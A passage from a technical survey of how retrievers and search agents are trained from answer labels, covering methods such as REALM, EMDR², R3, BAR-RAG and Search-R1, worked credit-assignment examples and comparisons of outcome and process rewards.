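| A, districts (evidence) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.735 | +0.535 |
| B, food tax (spurious) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.204 | −0.296 |
| C, rivers | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.061 | −0.239 |

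Under string matching, B gained the most because the retriever already preferred it. Here A gains the most despite having the lowest prior. If C listed the seven districts by name and the reader counted them correctly with probability 0.8, C would also gain (+0.211).

This depends on the reader telling A from B. If it is equally likely to copy "seven" from the food-tax sentence, with a probability of 0.9, the pushes become +0.079 for A, +0.198 for B and −0.277 for C, which are close to the string-matching values. When the retriever and reader train together, the mistake can reinforce itself, because a retriever that keeps supplying B leads the reader to learn to copy from passages like B.

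The signal can also disappear if the reader has already learned how many districts Alabama has. If it gives "seven" a probability of 0.9 whichever passage it reads, then *M* is also 0.9, every posterior equals its prior, and every gradient is zero, so the retriever learns nothing from the correct answer. The signal is still very weak if one passage helps slightly more than the others. With probabilities of 0.95 after A and 0.9 after the other two, the push on A is only +0.009, about a sixtieth of its value in the table.

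Guu and colleagues describe a related failure at the start of training. An untrained retriever returns irrelevant documents, so the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful gradient. They avoided this by first training the retriever on the inverse cloze task. They then trained both components to fill in names and dates deleted from Wikipedia sentences, using retrieved documents. They added an empty "null document" to the candidates so that credit could be assigned to it when the model didn't need retrieval. They also excluded the document each sentence came from because, as with ORQA, the retriever could otherwise learn just to look for exact string matches.

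### EMDR²: training on many passages at once

REALM's reader processed one document at a time. By 2021, the better readers processed dozens together, so the hidden choice was now a set of passages. There are far too many possible sets of 50 from 21 million passages to sum over. *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Sachan, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) handles this with a method called EMDR², which treats each passage in the set as contributing independently. One training step goes as follows.

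1. The retriever finds the 50 highest-scoring passages for the question.
2. The reader receives all 50 and trains to produce the correct answer from them, as it will have to at test time.
3. The same reader also reads each passage alone, and the program records the probability it gives to the correct answer.
4. The retriever trains on those 50 probabilities, using the posterior-minus-prior gradient.

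The objective adds the two parts together:

$$L = \log p(a \mid q, Z) + \log \sum_{k=1}^{50} \text{SG}\big(p(a \mid q, z_k)\big)\, p(z_k \mid q)$$

*Z* is the set of 50 passages and $z_k$ is one of them. SG ("stop gradient") makes the program treat the reader's single-passage probabilities as fixed numbers. Without it, the second part would also train the reader to answer from single passages, which isn't how anyone will use it. Every 500 steps, the program recomputes the vectors of all 21 million passages so that the search reflects the retriever's updates.

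The independence assumption matters for multi-hop questions. A passage saying that Billy Giles died in Belfast may do little by itself to make "pound sterling" more probable, even if the reader needs it together with a second passage to answer the question. Sachan and colleagues tested only Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, so their results don't show how much credit such passages lose.

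Before training on questions, the system trained on the inverse cloze task and then on filling in deleted names, as in REALM. The table gives exact-match scores on the test sets. Except for the first row, which has no retriever, all the results come from Sachan and colleagues' own code and use models of the same size.

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with no passages | 25.1 | 27.8 | 32.4 |
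| Retriever from pre-training only | 40.1 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| Retriever trained on labeled passages (DPR) | 48.3 | 66.3 | 45.2 |
| Pre-training, then labeled passages | 50.4 | 68.8 | 46.8 |
| EMDR² | 52.5 | 71.4 | 48.7 |

The second and last rows start from the same retriever and reader, so feedback from the reader added 8 to 12 points. It also did slightly better than passage labels. An earlier method from *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) let the retriever's scores influence the reader's attention but gave the retriever no explicit feedback on each passage. That method reached 49.2 on Natural Questions.

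The starting point mattered much less than it had for ORQA. On the Natural Questions development set, top-50 retrieval recall began at 66.4% for a retriever that had only been pre-trained and at 82.3% for one trained on labeled passages. Both reached 86.3%, and their final answer accuracy differed by less than half a point. But 66.4% is already a fairly good start. Sachan and colleagues didn't test a very poor retriever, because earlier work had found that training from one fails.

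They also changed the retriever's half of the objective. One version left out the reader's probabilities and treated all 50 passages as equally good. Its exact match on the Natural Questions development set fell to 14.1, below the 26.0 of a reader with no passages. Another version kept the reader's probabilities but left out the retriever's prior. It scored 49.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 50.4 for EMDR², but on WebQuestions its training diverged and it scored 28.8, compared with 49.9 for EMDR². Each result comes from a single training run.

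Sachan and colleagues give a few examples in which the top passage became more relevant. The recall figures presumably count passages that contain the answer string, since TriviaQA and WebQuestions have no gold passages.

### Distilling the reader's attention

As a reader that takes in many passages generates each word of the answer, it assigns attention scores, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to that word. In December 2020, Gautier Izacard and Edouard Grave proposed FiD-KD, a method that uses these scores as labels for the retriever. It adds up the attention on each passage and converts the totals into probabilities. It then trains the retriever to reproduce them by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training one model to imitate another's outputs in this way is called distillation.

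FiD-KD scored 49.6 on Natural Questions and 68.8 on TriviaQA. It used 100 passages per question and several cycles of training the reader and then the retriever, and its best results required a retriever trained on labeled passages. *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) adapts the technique to decoder-only language models, the design behind most current chatbots, by using the attention from the answer's words to each document.

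Attention shows which passages influenced the reader's output, which may not be the ones that support the answer. A reader that copies "seven" from the food-tax sentence will attend to that sentence, and distillation then trains the retriever to fetch it. A reader that can answer without the passages may spread its attention evenly over A, B and C, which makes each target probability one third. The push on each passage is its target probability minus the retriever's current one, so the pushes are +0.133, −0.167 and +0.033. This trains the retriever to score all three equally, including the one about rivers.

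### Labels from a frozen language model

These systems had readers of a few hundred million parameters, small enough to train alongside a retriever. Today the reader is usually a general-purpose language model with billions of parameters, which may be expensive to retrain or available only through a company's interface. Much of the later work therefore leaves the reader unchanged and uses its probabilities to label passages.

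*W-RAG* (Nian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to choose passages for training the retriever. For each training question, BM25 retrieves 100 passages. The program puts each passage into a prompt with the question and the correct answer, then averages the log-probabilities that the model gives to the words of the answer. The passage with the highest average becomes the positive example. Labeling 2,000 questions took about two days on one graphics processor.

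The labels identified relevant passages much better than BM25's ranking did. On MS MARCO, a dataset of real Bing queries, the top-ranked passages included 52.4% of the passages that annotators marked as relevant, compared with 16.9% for BM25. Further down the list, the ranking means little, since the 50th and 51st passages differed in answer probability by about 0.00003.

Nian and colleagues then trained the same retriever on these labels and, separately, on human labels. The figures are the percentage of relevant passages in the top five.

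| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | WebQuestions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 50.9 |
| Trained on Llama 3's labels | 42.7 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 58.9 |
| Trained on human labels | 47.2 | 20.7 | 22.6 | 59.1 |

The model's labels helped almost as much as human labels on SQuAD and MS MARCO, but less than half as much on Natural Questions. The experiment was small, with a corpus of 500,000 passages for each dataset.

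Always choosing the top passage has a drawback when the model can answer the question without one. Such a question has almost no effect on the retriever under EMDR², but W-RAG still trains on the top-scoring passage as a full positive, however small its lead. Nian and colleagues don't report how many of their labels depended on such small differences.

### R3: learning from the retriever's own results

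W-RAG labels its passages once, before training. R3, described in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), keeps labeling new passages as the retriever changes. It also uses a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

1. Before training, the reader answers each question 100 times, each time from a different retrieved passage. A passage is positive if the output contains an accepted answer and negative if it doesn't. The program drops any question whose passages are all positive or all negative.
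2. For each remaining question, it notes the highest probability of the correct answer among the negative passages and the lowest among the positive ones.
3. During training, the current retriever fetches 20 passages. One that makes the answer more probable than any of the original negatives did becomes a positive. One that makes it less probable than all the original positives did becomes a negative. The program discards those in between.
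4. The retriever trains to score a positive above a negative, and the process repeats.

Zhou and Chen call this reinforcement learning because the labels come from trying out the retriever's own choices, but the update is contrastive learning, the standard way to train a retriever on positive and negative examples. Dropping one-sided questions also removes those that the reader gets right with every passage. The retriever could learn nothing from those questions.

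With one passage in the prompt, accuracy (the share of outputs containing an accepted answer) rose from 42.2% to 47.8% on Natural Questions, from 62.0% to 65.8% on TriviaQA and from 39.1% to 47.1% on HotpotQA. Accuracy rose most on HotpotQA, even though most of its questions need two passages and the reader had only one. The missing fact must often have come from somewhere other than that passage.

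Zhou and Chen also checked how often the top passage contained the answer string. On TriviaQA, this share fell from 56.1% to 53.9% with training, while accuracy rose. The reader must therefore have answered at least 5.9% of the questions correctly from a passage without the answer string before training, and at least 11.9% afterwards. Some of those passages may support the answer in other words, while others may only help the reader remember it. In one of Zhou and Chen's examples, the question is who sang "Buddy, Can You Spare a Dime?" and the retrieved passage covers the song's writers and political reception but names no singer. The reader answered that Bing Crosby performed it first, which counts as correct, so the passage would be a positive under R3's rule.

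Another result suggests that the retriever was partly learning to choose passages that suit one reader. On PubHealth, a set of health claims to judge true or false, accuracy with Llama 3 rose from 65.7% to 69.5% over the second phase of training. But when Zhou and Chen gave the same retriever's passages to another model, Mistral, accuracy fell from 49.8% to 46.7%. Passages that settle a claim should help both models. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the gains did carry over to all three other models they tried.

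Answer probability is an effective way to pick passages that lead to correct outputs. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, choosing the passage out of 100 that made the correct letter most probable raised accuracy from 58.1% to 95.6%. But with only a few answer options and 100 passages to try, some passage will probably lead the reader to the right letter by accident. Zhou and Chen did not measure how many of their positives support the answer.

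### BAR-RAG: avoiding passages that give the answer away

All the methods so far prefer the passage that makes the answer most obvious. In *Rethinking the Reranker* (ICML 2026), Sun, Jiang and colleagues argue that a reader trained on passages that state the answer outright learns to match patterns, and then fails when the evidence is scattered or surrounded by distractions. Their system, BAR-RAG, instead trains the reader on evidence of intermediate difficulty.

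A second language model, the selector, chooses five passages from the 25 that an ordinary retriever returns. For each question it proposes eight such sets, and the reader answers ten times from each. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers, the main part of the selector's reward is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\hat{p}}{c},\ \frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-c}\right)$$

with *c* set to 0.5. The reward is 1 when the reader is right half the time and falls to 0 when it is always right or always wrong. A smaller reward favors passages that the retriever scored highly. After training the selector, Sun and colleagues freeze it and train the reader by reinforcement on the sets it chooses, then repeat both stages. At test time they discard the selector, and the reader gets the retriever's top five passages.

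For Alabama, the formula oddly gives the same reward, 0.2, to a set whose only useful passage is A, from which the reader is right 90% of the time, and to a set that has only B, from which it is right 10% of the time. The reward measures difficulty, which has several causes. The reader may be right half the time because it has to combine two passages, or because it is guessing between two numbers.

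With Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, exact match averaged over seven datasets was 26.9 with ordinary retrieval and no training, 31.8 after standard fine-tuning on retrieved passages, and 39.1 with BAR-RAG. Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 10.3 points across three readers, which matches the gain over the untrained readers. The average gain over the fine-tuned readers is about 5.8 points.

The paper's own ablations raise doubts about how much of this improvement comes from the choice of evidence. On three of the datasets, the full system averaged 44.2, compared with 35.8 for standard fine-tuning. Without the selector, a reader trained by reinforcement on ordinary retrieved passages averaged 42.2, so most of the improvement over fine-tuning didn't need the selector. On HotpotQA, where combining passages matters most, the reader did better without the selector (41.9) than with it (38.8).

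Sun and colleagues tested whether the reader depends on the passages it cites. Removing those passages cut exact match on Natural Questions from 46.9 to 20.4, and keeping only those passages gave 47.3, so the reader clearly uses what it cites. But a reader that copied "seven" from the food-tax passage and cited it would show the same drop. They also ran the test only on BAR-RAG, so it doesn't show whether their training made the reader more dependent on evidence than fine-tuning would have.

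An example from Sun and colleagues shows how an answer label can mislead this kind of training. The question asks which retired Argentine forward was a main player for Valencia CF, and the accepted answer is Claudio López. Over three rounds, the selector moves the two passages about López down the list and surrounds them with passages that Sun and colleagues mark as misleading. One of these misleading passages describes Mario Kempes as a retired Argentine forward and among Valencia's most iconic players. It supports "Kempes" as an answer to the question as worded, but a reader that gave that answer would be marked wrong.

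## Is a reward for the final answer enough to train a search agent?

A search agent usually works with a fixed search engine, so training has to change which queries the agent writes and when it stops. Developers use reinforcement learning for this, because the gradients described in the previous section adjust numerical scores for passages and can't pass backwards through a search engine to the words of a query. The agent tries to answer a question and receives a reward, and training makes the behavior that earned a high reward more likely. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward.

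### How Search-R1 trains an agent

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that later studies often use as their baseline. Its basic unit is the rollout, which is one complete attempt at a question, including all the searches.

1. The model receives a question and a short instruction to reason first, search if it lacks some knowledge, and mark its final answer. The instruction gives no advice on how to search.
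2. The model writes some reasoning, followed by either a query or an answer.
3. If it writes a query, the program sends this to the search engine and pastes the top three passages into the text. The model then continues writing from there.
4. If it writes neither, the program adds a line telling it to rethink.
5. The rollout ends when the model answers or uses up its allowance of actions.
6. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the accepted one and 0 otherwise.

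A search agent's rollout mixes the model's own words with text retrieved from Wikipedia. Training makes the words in a successful rollout more likely, which makes no sense for the Wikipedia text, which the model didn't write. Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved text, so the model reads it but isn't trained to produce it. Average exact match over seven datasets was 43.1% with masking and 34.3% without.

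The agent trained on questions and answers from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it scored 43.1%, compared with 30.4% for an untrained model that retrieved passages once and 27.6% for a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same questions but without a search engine. The agent also learned to search more often as training went on. The outcome reward alone therefore taught it to search, and searching improved its score.

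The search engine helped more on PopQA than on TriviaQA. On PopQA, the agent scored 45.7%, compared with 20.2% for the model without a search engine. On TriviaQA, the scores were 63.8% and 53.9%, so a model that never searched could have earned most of the reward.

### The same credit for every word

Most of the later studies use a version of the recipe based on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from work on mathematical reasoning. The model makes several rollouts for the same question, and the program compares their rewards. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout *i*, its advantage is

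$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the rollouts for that question. Training makes every word the model wrote in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. (Search-R1's default method, PPO, uses a second network to predict rewards, so its advantages can vary from word to word, but they come from the same final reward.)

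Suppose an agent tries five times to say what currency people use where Billy Giles died, and the only accepted answer is "pound sterling".

| Rollout | What the agent did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found Belfast, then Northern Ireland, then its currency | pound sterling | 1 | +1.10 |
| 2 | Found Belfast, then assumed it was in the Republic of Ireland | euro | 0 | −0.73 |
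| 3 | Searched for a different Billy Giles | US dollar | 0 | −0.73 |
| 4 | Didn't search, and guessed that the name was British | pound sterling | 1 | +1.10 |
| 5 | Found the same passages as rollout 1 | pound | 0 | −0.73 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the sample standard deviation is 0.548, so a correct rollout gets 0.6/0.548, or +1.10, and a wrong one gets −0.4/0.548, or −0.73. These values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by five instead of four when computing the variance would give +1.22 and −0.82.

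The guess in rollout 4 gets as much credit as the full search in rollout 1. Rollout 5 found all the evidence, but training discourages its searches as strongly as the useless one in rollout 3. If rollouts 1 and 2 start with the same query, training makes that query more likely in one case and less likely in the other. Test scores that check only the final answer have the same weakness. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two agents with equal exact match, one that searched and one that ignored the search tool and answered from memory.

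Training can still work because these errors partly cancel out over many rollouts. Roughly, a behavior becomes more likely if the rollouts that include it score above the average for their question, which resembles the previous section's rule for crediting passages. If searching leads to the right answer 60% of the time and guessing 30%, training will tend to make searching more common.

An agent rewarded only for its final answer learns to search only if searching improves its answers. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up to Search-R1, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained one agent with a search engine that returned random passages. It quickly learned to stop searching, and still answered 24.1% of test questions correctly on average, including 49.4% on TriviaQA. An agent trained with BM25 searched more and more often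 to make up for the weak results. An agent trained with a good neural retriever searched a moderate number of times and averaged 43.0%.

On hard enough questions, guessing hardly ever produces the right answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions for which some agents had retrieved gold evidence and others hadn't. Agents with the evidence answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those without it. An outcome reward on such questions would seldom reinforce a guess.

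But hard questions can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. If all five rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Token F1 would give rollout 5 a reward of 0.67 for "pound", which separates it from the rollouts that were completely wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue, using five rollouts per question. After equal amounts of training, exact match averaged 27.1% with an exact-match reward and 30.5% with a token-F1 reward, up from 9.2% before training. They suspect that the exact-match reward left most groups tied at zero, though they didn't record how often this happened.

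A single lucky guess can also have a large effect. If only one of five rollouts is correct, its advantage is +1.79 and each of the others gets −0.45. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantages on questions where nearly all attempts have the same result. A correct guess is therefore reinforced most strongly when every other attempt fails, which may well happen if the corpus doesn't contain the evidence.

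### Questions with missing evidence

Gold evidence is often missing from the corpus in a standard training setup. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 9,000 training questions from the multi-hop datasets HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. They compared the supporting documents with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most such studies search, including Search-R1. Gold evidence was missing for 3,321 of the questions.

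An agent trained with the Search-R1 method answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, even though it couldn't find the evidence. The questions would have been harmless if it had failed every time, because it would have learned nothing from them.

| Results on the 3,321 questions | Questions | Learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout wrong | 1,624 | None |
| Some right, some wrong | 866 | Yes |
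| Every rollout right | 831 | None |

The 866 questions with mixed results make up almost 10% of the training set. On each one, training reinforced what the agent wrote in the successful rollouts, even though the agent couldn't have retrieved the full gold evidence. Three other training methods produced between 698 and 890 such questions.

Zhao and colleagues attribute these correct answers largely to memory, but there are other possible explanations. Some of the 3,321 questions may have been answerable from passages that the annotators didn't mark, as with the HotpotQA question about Sang-Wook Cheong. HotpotQA also has yes-or-no questions, which an agent can guess. The agent made eight attempts at each question, and eight random guesses at a yes-or-no question will almost always include both right and wrong answers. The 866 is best seen as a count of questions where training could reward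 an answer without the gold evidence, rather than a count of memorized facts.

Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents to the corpus and trained again. When tested on the repaired corpus, the Search-R1 agent scored 49.5% on exact match if trained on that corpus and 43.7% if trained on the original. The other three methods gained about 2 to 5 points from training on the repaired corpus. The four methods differed by about 5 points on the repaired corpus, but by only about 1 point when both training and testing used the original. Search-R1 ranked first on the repaired corpus but third on the original, so earlier comparisons of training methods on the original corpus may not be reliable.

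To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues dropped the questions with missing evidence and trained on the rest with each corpus. The choice of corpus then changed scores by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. The Search-R1 agent scored about 46% with either corpus, compared with 43.7% when it trained on all 9,000 questions with the original corpus. Removing over a third of the training questions therefore improved the agent. If this holds up in repeated runs, a little over 2 of the 5.8 points gained from the repair came from avoiding misleading questions, and the rest came from having more questions with evidence to find.

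An outcome reward also gives the agent no incentive to decline to answer when the evidence is missing, because declining earns the same zero as a wrong guess. *EchoSpec* (2026) found that, on questions whose evidence had been deleted, Search-R1 training cut the rate at which a model declined to answer from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward scores the steps within a rollout and is meant to improve on an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer. Zhao and colleagues compared a plain outcome reward with three process-reward methods that don't need evidence labels.

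- GiGPO looks for points in different rollouts where the agent was in a similar situation, and compares how well each next step turned out.
- IGPO rewards a search according to how much it raises the model's own probability of the correct answer, much like the signal that trained retrievers in the previous section.
- Tree-GRPO restarts some rollouts from a point partway through and compares the branches.

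They tested these with three models and two formats for search requests. The Hermes format matches what the two chat models had already learned, and the other format comes from Search-R1. All the runs in the table used the repaired corpus, and the figures are exact match scores averaged over five datasets.

| Model and format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | **49.5** | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
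| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | **45.2** | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 format | 42.4 | **45.4** | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 format | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | **41.3** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 format | **45.5** | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The outcome reward had the best average in three of the five settings. IGPO nearly matched it with Qwen3-8B but did very badly with the base model. Zhao and colleagues think the probability a weaker model assigns to the correct answer is too noisy to show which searches helped.

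These scores don't show whether the agents had become better at finding evidence, so Zhao and colleagues also examined individual queries. They ran the four Qwen3-8B agents on 2,000 new questions with annotated evidence. At each step, they gave the untrained model the trained agent's search history and asked it to write the next query. They compared the two queries by recall (the share of the supporting documents that a query retrieved) and by how much the results overlapped with earlier ones.

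| Training | Searches per question | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 2.00 | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 8.7% |

After training on the outcome reward, the agent's queries found fewer of the supporting documents than the untrained model's queries did. They also returned fewer repeated documents, so the agent may have learned to vary its searches. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the untrained model was explicitly asked for a query and didn't have to decide whether to search, so it doesn't show how well that model would have searched by itself. Still, better queries can't explain why training improved the answers. The agent may have become better at reading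 the results, knowing when to stop or guessing, but the experiment doesn't separate these.

The agent trained with GiGPO wrote queries with much higher recall than the agent trained on outcomes alone, but it answered slightly fewer of these questions correctly (63.5% compared with 64.0%). GiGPO discounts rewards that come many steps later, which Zhao and colleagues think encourages short searches. IGPO can reward every additional search, and its agent searched the most and got many repeated results.

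Most of the methods did worse when they were allowed more searches. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit from 4 searches to 32, the outcome-only agent's score fell from 49.5% to 43.3%. GiGPO and IGPO lost about as much, even though they score individual steps.

A study with a more favorable result for process rewards is Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*. They describe the conflict in the Giles example, where one mistake near the end counts against every good step before it. Their method, ReasonRAG, scores a partly finished search by letting the model complete it *k* times:

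$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the F1 score of the final answer in completion *i*, $n_i$ is the total number of steps, and $\alpha$ is a number up to 1 that penalizes long searches. The language model GPT-4o explored alternative steps for 4,603 questions, and the scores were used to form about 13,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse step. A 7-billion-parameter model was then trained to prefer the better step in each pair.

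ReasonRAG averaged 34.5% exact match over five datasets, while outcome-reward training on the same roughly 5,000 questions averaged 21.3%. The untrained model scored 22.0%, so the outcome reward didn't help at this scale. With 10,000 questions, outcome-reward training reached 32.0%. ReasonRAG needed fewer questions, but GPT-4o, a stronger model, generated its training steps. Imitating the preferred steps gave only 23.9%, so copying GPT-4o doesn't explain the result by itself, but the experiment doesn't show how well ReasonRAG's scoring would work with steps from a weaker model.

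ReasonRAG's step scores still come entirely from the final answer, and its length penalty means that training would reinforce a guess over a researched answer whenever the guess happened to be right. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, an agent that correctly answers "pound sterling" at once scores 0.9. An agent that makes three searches, extracts evidence after each and then gives the same answer takes seven steps and scores 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

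### Rewards for finding evidence

A reward can also depend on what the agent retrieves. In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin, Yoon and colleagues gave partial credit for good searches by adding a bonus of 0.1 when the final answer was wrong but a retrieved passage contained the correct answer string. Average exact match fell in three of four comparisons (from 38.9% to 34.0%, 43.4% to 41.9% and 42.0% to 41.0%) and rose slightly in the fourth (from 38.2% to 38.5%). Larger bonuses made the results worse. They concluded that the outcome reward already encourages good queries, because finding relevant information makes a correct answer more likely.

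Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They built a training set of 14,000 questions, most of them multi-hop, by joining facts from the database Wikidata. For each step, they recorded the Wikipedia passages that support it, which ensured that the corpus contained the evidence for every question. They then compared three signals.

- Evidence coverage is the share of a question's steps for which the agent has retrieved all the required passages.
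- Coverage with dependencies counts a step only if the agent has also found the evidence for the steps it depends on.
- Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains the final answer, and 0 before that.

One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A search returned a passage identifying the monarch as Naratheinkha and another saying that Narathu was a king of the Pagan dynasty, but not the evidence that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Coverage is 2/3 because the search found two of the three required pieces of evidence. Coverage with dependencies is only 1/3, because the dynasty doesn't count until the agent has established who the father was. Answer match needs no evidence labels, but it would give full credit to any passage that mentions the Pagan dynasty.

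Huang and colleagues used each signal in two ways. In the first, they added a quarter of the final signal to the reward for the whole rollout. In the second, they left that reward unchanged and credited individual searches. They compared how much new evidence each search found with how much searches at the same step found in other rollouts for the same question, and applied the difference only to the words of the query. The agents used a 4-billion-parameter model, and the table gives average F1 over seven datasets. Training on the outcome reward alone, which was also F1, gave 51.25.

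| Signal | Credit to the whole rollout | Credit to each search |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Every version beat the outcome reward alone, and giving credit to each search worked better for all three signals. To test whether the credit had to go to the right search, Huang and colleagues shuffled it among searches at the same step in different rollouts. The score fell from 54.34 to 52.22 for coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 for answer match, which is below the score for the outcome reward alone.

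They also tested whether the extra signal was useful mainly for questions where all five rollouts had the same answer score, since an outcome reward provides no training signal there. F1 was 52.07 with coverage credit only on those tied questions and 54.02 with it only on the others, nearly as high as with credit on both. Most of the benefit therefore came from questions where the outcome reward already provided a signal, which suggests that some of its credit had been going to the wrong searches.

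The agent did find more evidence when it received coverage credit for each search. On 1,200 questions that Huang and colleagues had set aside, average coverage was 32.0%, compared with 27.5% after training on outcomes alone, with almost the same number of searches. The number of questions with complete evidence rose from 142 to 167. Even with this credit, the agent retrieved all the evidence for only 14% of the questions, which closely resembled its training questions and in some cases used the same passages.

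At any given level of coverage, the two agents had similar answer scores, so the extra reward seems to have improved how the agent looked for evidence more than how it used what it found. This is only suggestive, because the two agents didn't reach a given level of coverage on the same questions.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies use "process reward" for different kinds of information. GiGPO, Tree-GRPO and ReasonRAG divide the final answer score among the steps, while IGPO uses the model's own probability of the correct answer. All of these can credit a step that leads to a right answer without evidence. Huang and colleagues' coverage signal adds a record of the passages needed, which the answer doesn't contain.

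Those labels can't explain the whole difference, because answer match, which uses only the answer string, also helped when each search got its own credit. It gained 2.26 points, almost three-quarters of the gain from coverage. The labels mattered most on multi-hop questions, where coverage gained 4.81 points and answer match gained 3.07. That makes sense, since a passage about Belfast can be essential to the Giles question without mentioning the pound. On single-hop questions, answer match did slightly better than coverage.

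The effect of a bonus also depends on which rollouts receive it. Jin and colleagues' follow-up gave its bonus only after wrong answers, while Huang and colleagues gave theirs whether the answer was right or wrong. The five Giles rollouts show the difference. The advantages below use exact match as the answer score and leave out the follow-up's separate reward for correct formatting.

| Rollout | Evidence found | Outcome only | 0.1 bonus after wrong answers | 0.25 × coverage for every rollout |
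|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full search | 3 of 3 | +1.10 | +1.09 | +1.29 |
| 2, "euro" | 1 of 3 | −0.73 | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| 3, wrong person | 0 of 3 | −0.73 | −0.79 | −0.91 |
| 4, guess | 0 of 3 | +1.10 | +1.09 | +0.85 |
| 5, "pound" | 3 of 3 | −0.73 | −0.60 | −0.47 |

The bonus after wrong answers helps rollout 5 a little but doesn't distinguish the guess from the full search. The coverage bonus separates them, although the guess keeps a large positive advantage. Credit for each search corrects a different error. It would reduce the penalty on the useful first query in rollout 2 and increase the penalty on the one in rollout 3. But rollout 4 has no query to credit, so the guess would keep its full +1.10.

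Another difference is that Huang and colleagues' corpus contained the evidence for every training question. Jin and colleagues' follow-up to Search-R1 trained partly on HotpotQA with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which probably lacked the evidence for some questions, and a retrieval bonus can do little for those. This may partly explain why answer match, as a bonus for the whole rollout, helped in Huang and colleagues' experiments but not in Jin and colleagues'. It can't explain the mixed results for GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, because Zhao and colleagues compared those methods on the repaired corpus.

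ReasonRAG's large advantage is probably due in large part to the small training set, because doubling the number of questions used to train with the outcome reward cut the gap from 13.2 points to 2.5. No study has yet varied the signal, the placement of credit and the availability of evidence together with the same model, so how much each contributes is unknown.

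## Under what conditions do answer labels identify the right evidence?

An outcome reward can give a correct guess as much credit as an answer found through a full search, yet training on answers has often improved the choice of evidence too. Mathematics can explain part of this improvement. The question is whether a system that reaches the lowest possible answer loss must also choose the right evidence, which the answer labels don't show.

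Let $R_{ans}$ be the probability that the system gives a wrong answer, and $R_{ev}$ the probability that it relies on a passage that doesn't support the answer. The labels identify the evidence if every model that training could produce satisfies

$$R_{ans} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; R_{ev} = 0$$

The answer label for the Alabama question can't identify the right evidence on its own, because a system that copies "seven" from the food-tax passage has no answer loss. If labels identify the right evidence at all, it's because a model has to apply the same rule to many questions, and most wrong rules eventually produce a wrong answer.

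*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that when the data don't uniquely determine the hidden quantities, estimating them again may give conflicting results. For example, two retrievers trained on the same data could have equal answer scores but prefer different passages.

Optimization is a separate problem, because training may not find a rule even if it is the only one that fits all the labels. Training can also settle on the right rule when several fit.

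### Hidden labels behind a visible output

The clearest theorem comes from a simpler problem than retrieval. In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) consider a model that classifies each of *M* items. A known function σ combines the *M* hidden labels into one visible label, which is the only label used in training. For example, the model sees images of a handwritten 3 and 5, and the visible label is their sum, 8. Other pairs, such as 2 and 6 or 0 and 8, have the same sum.

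Their condition, *M*-unambiguity, compares cases in which all *M* items have the same label:

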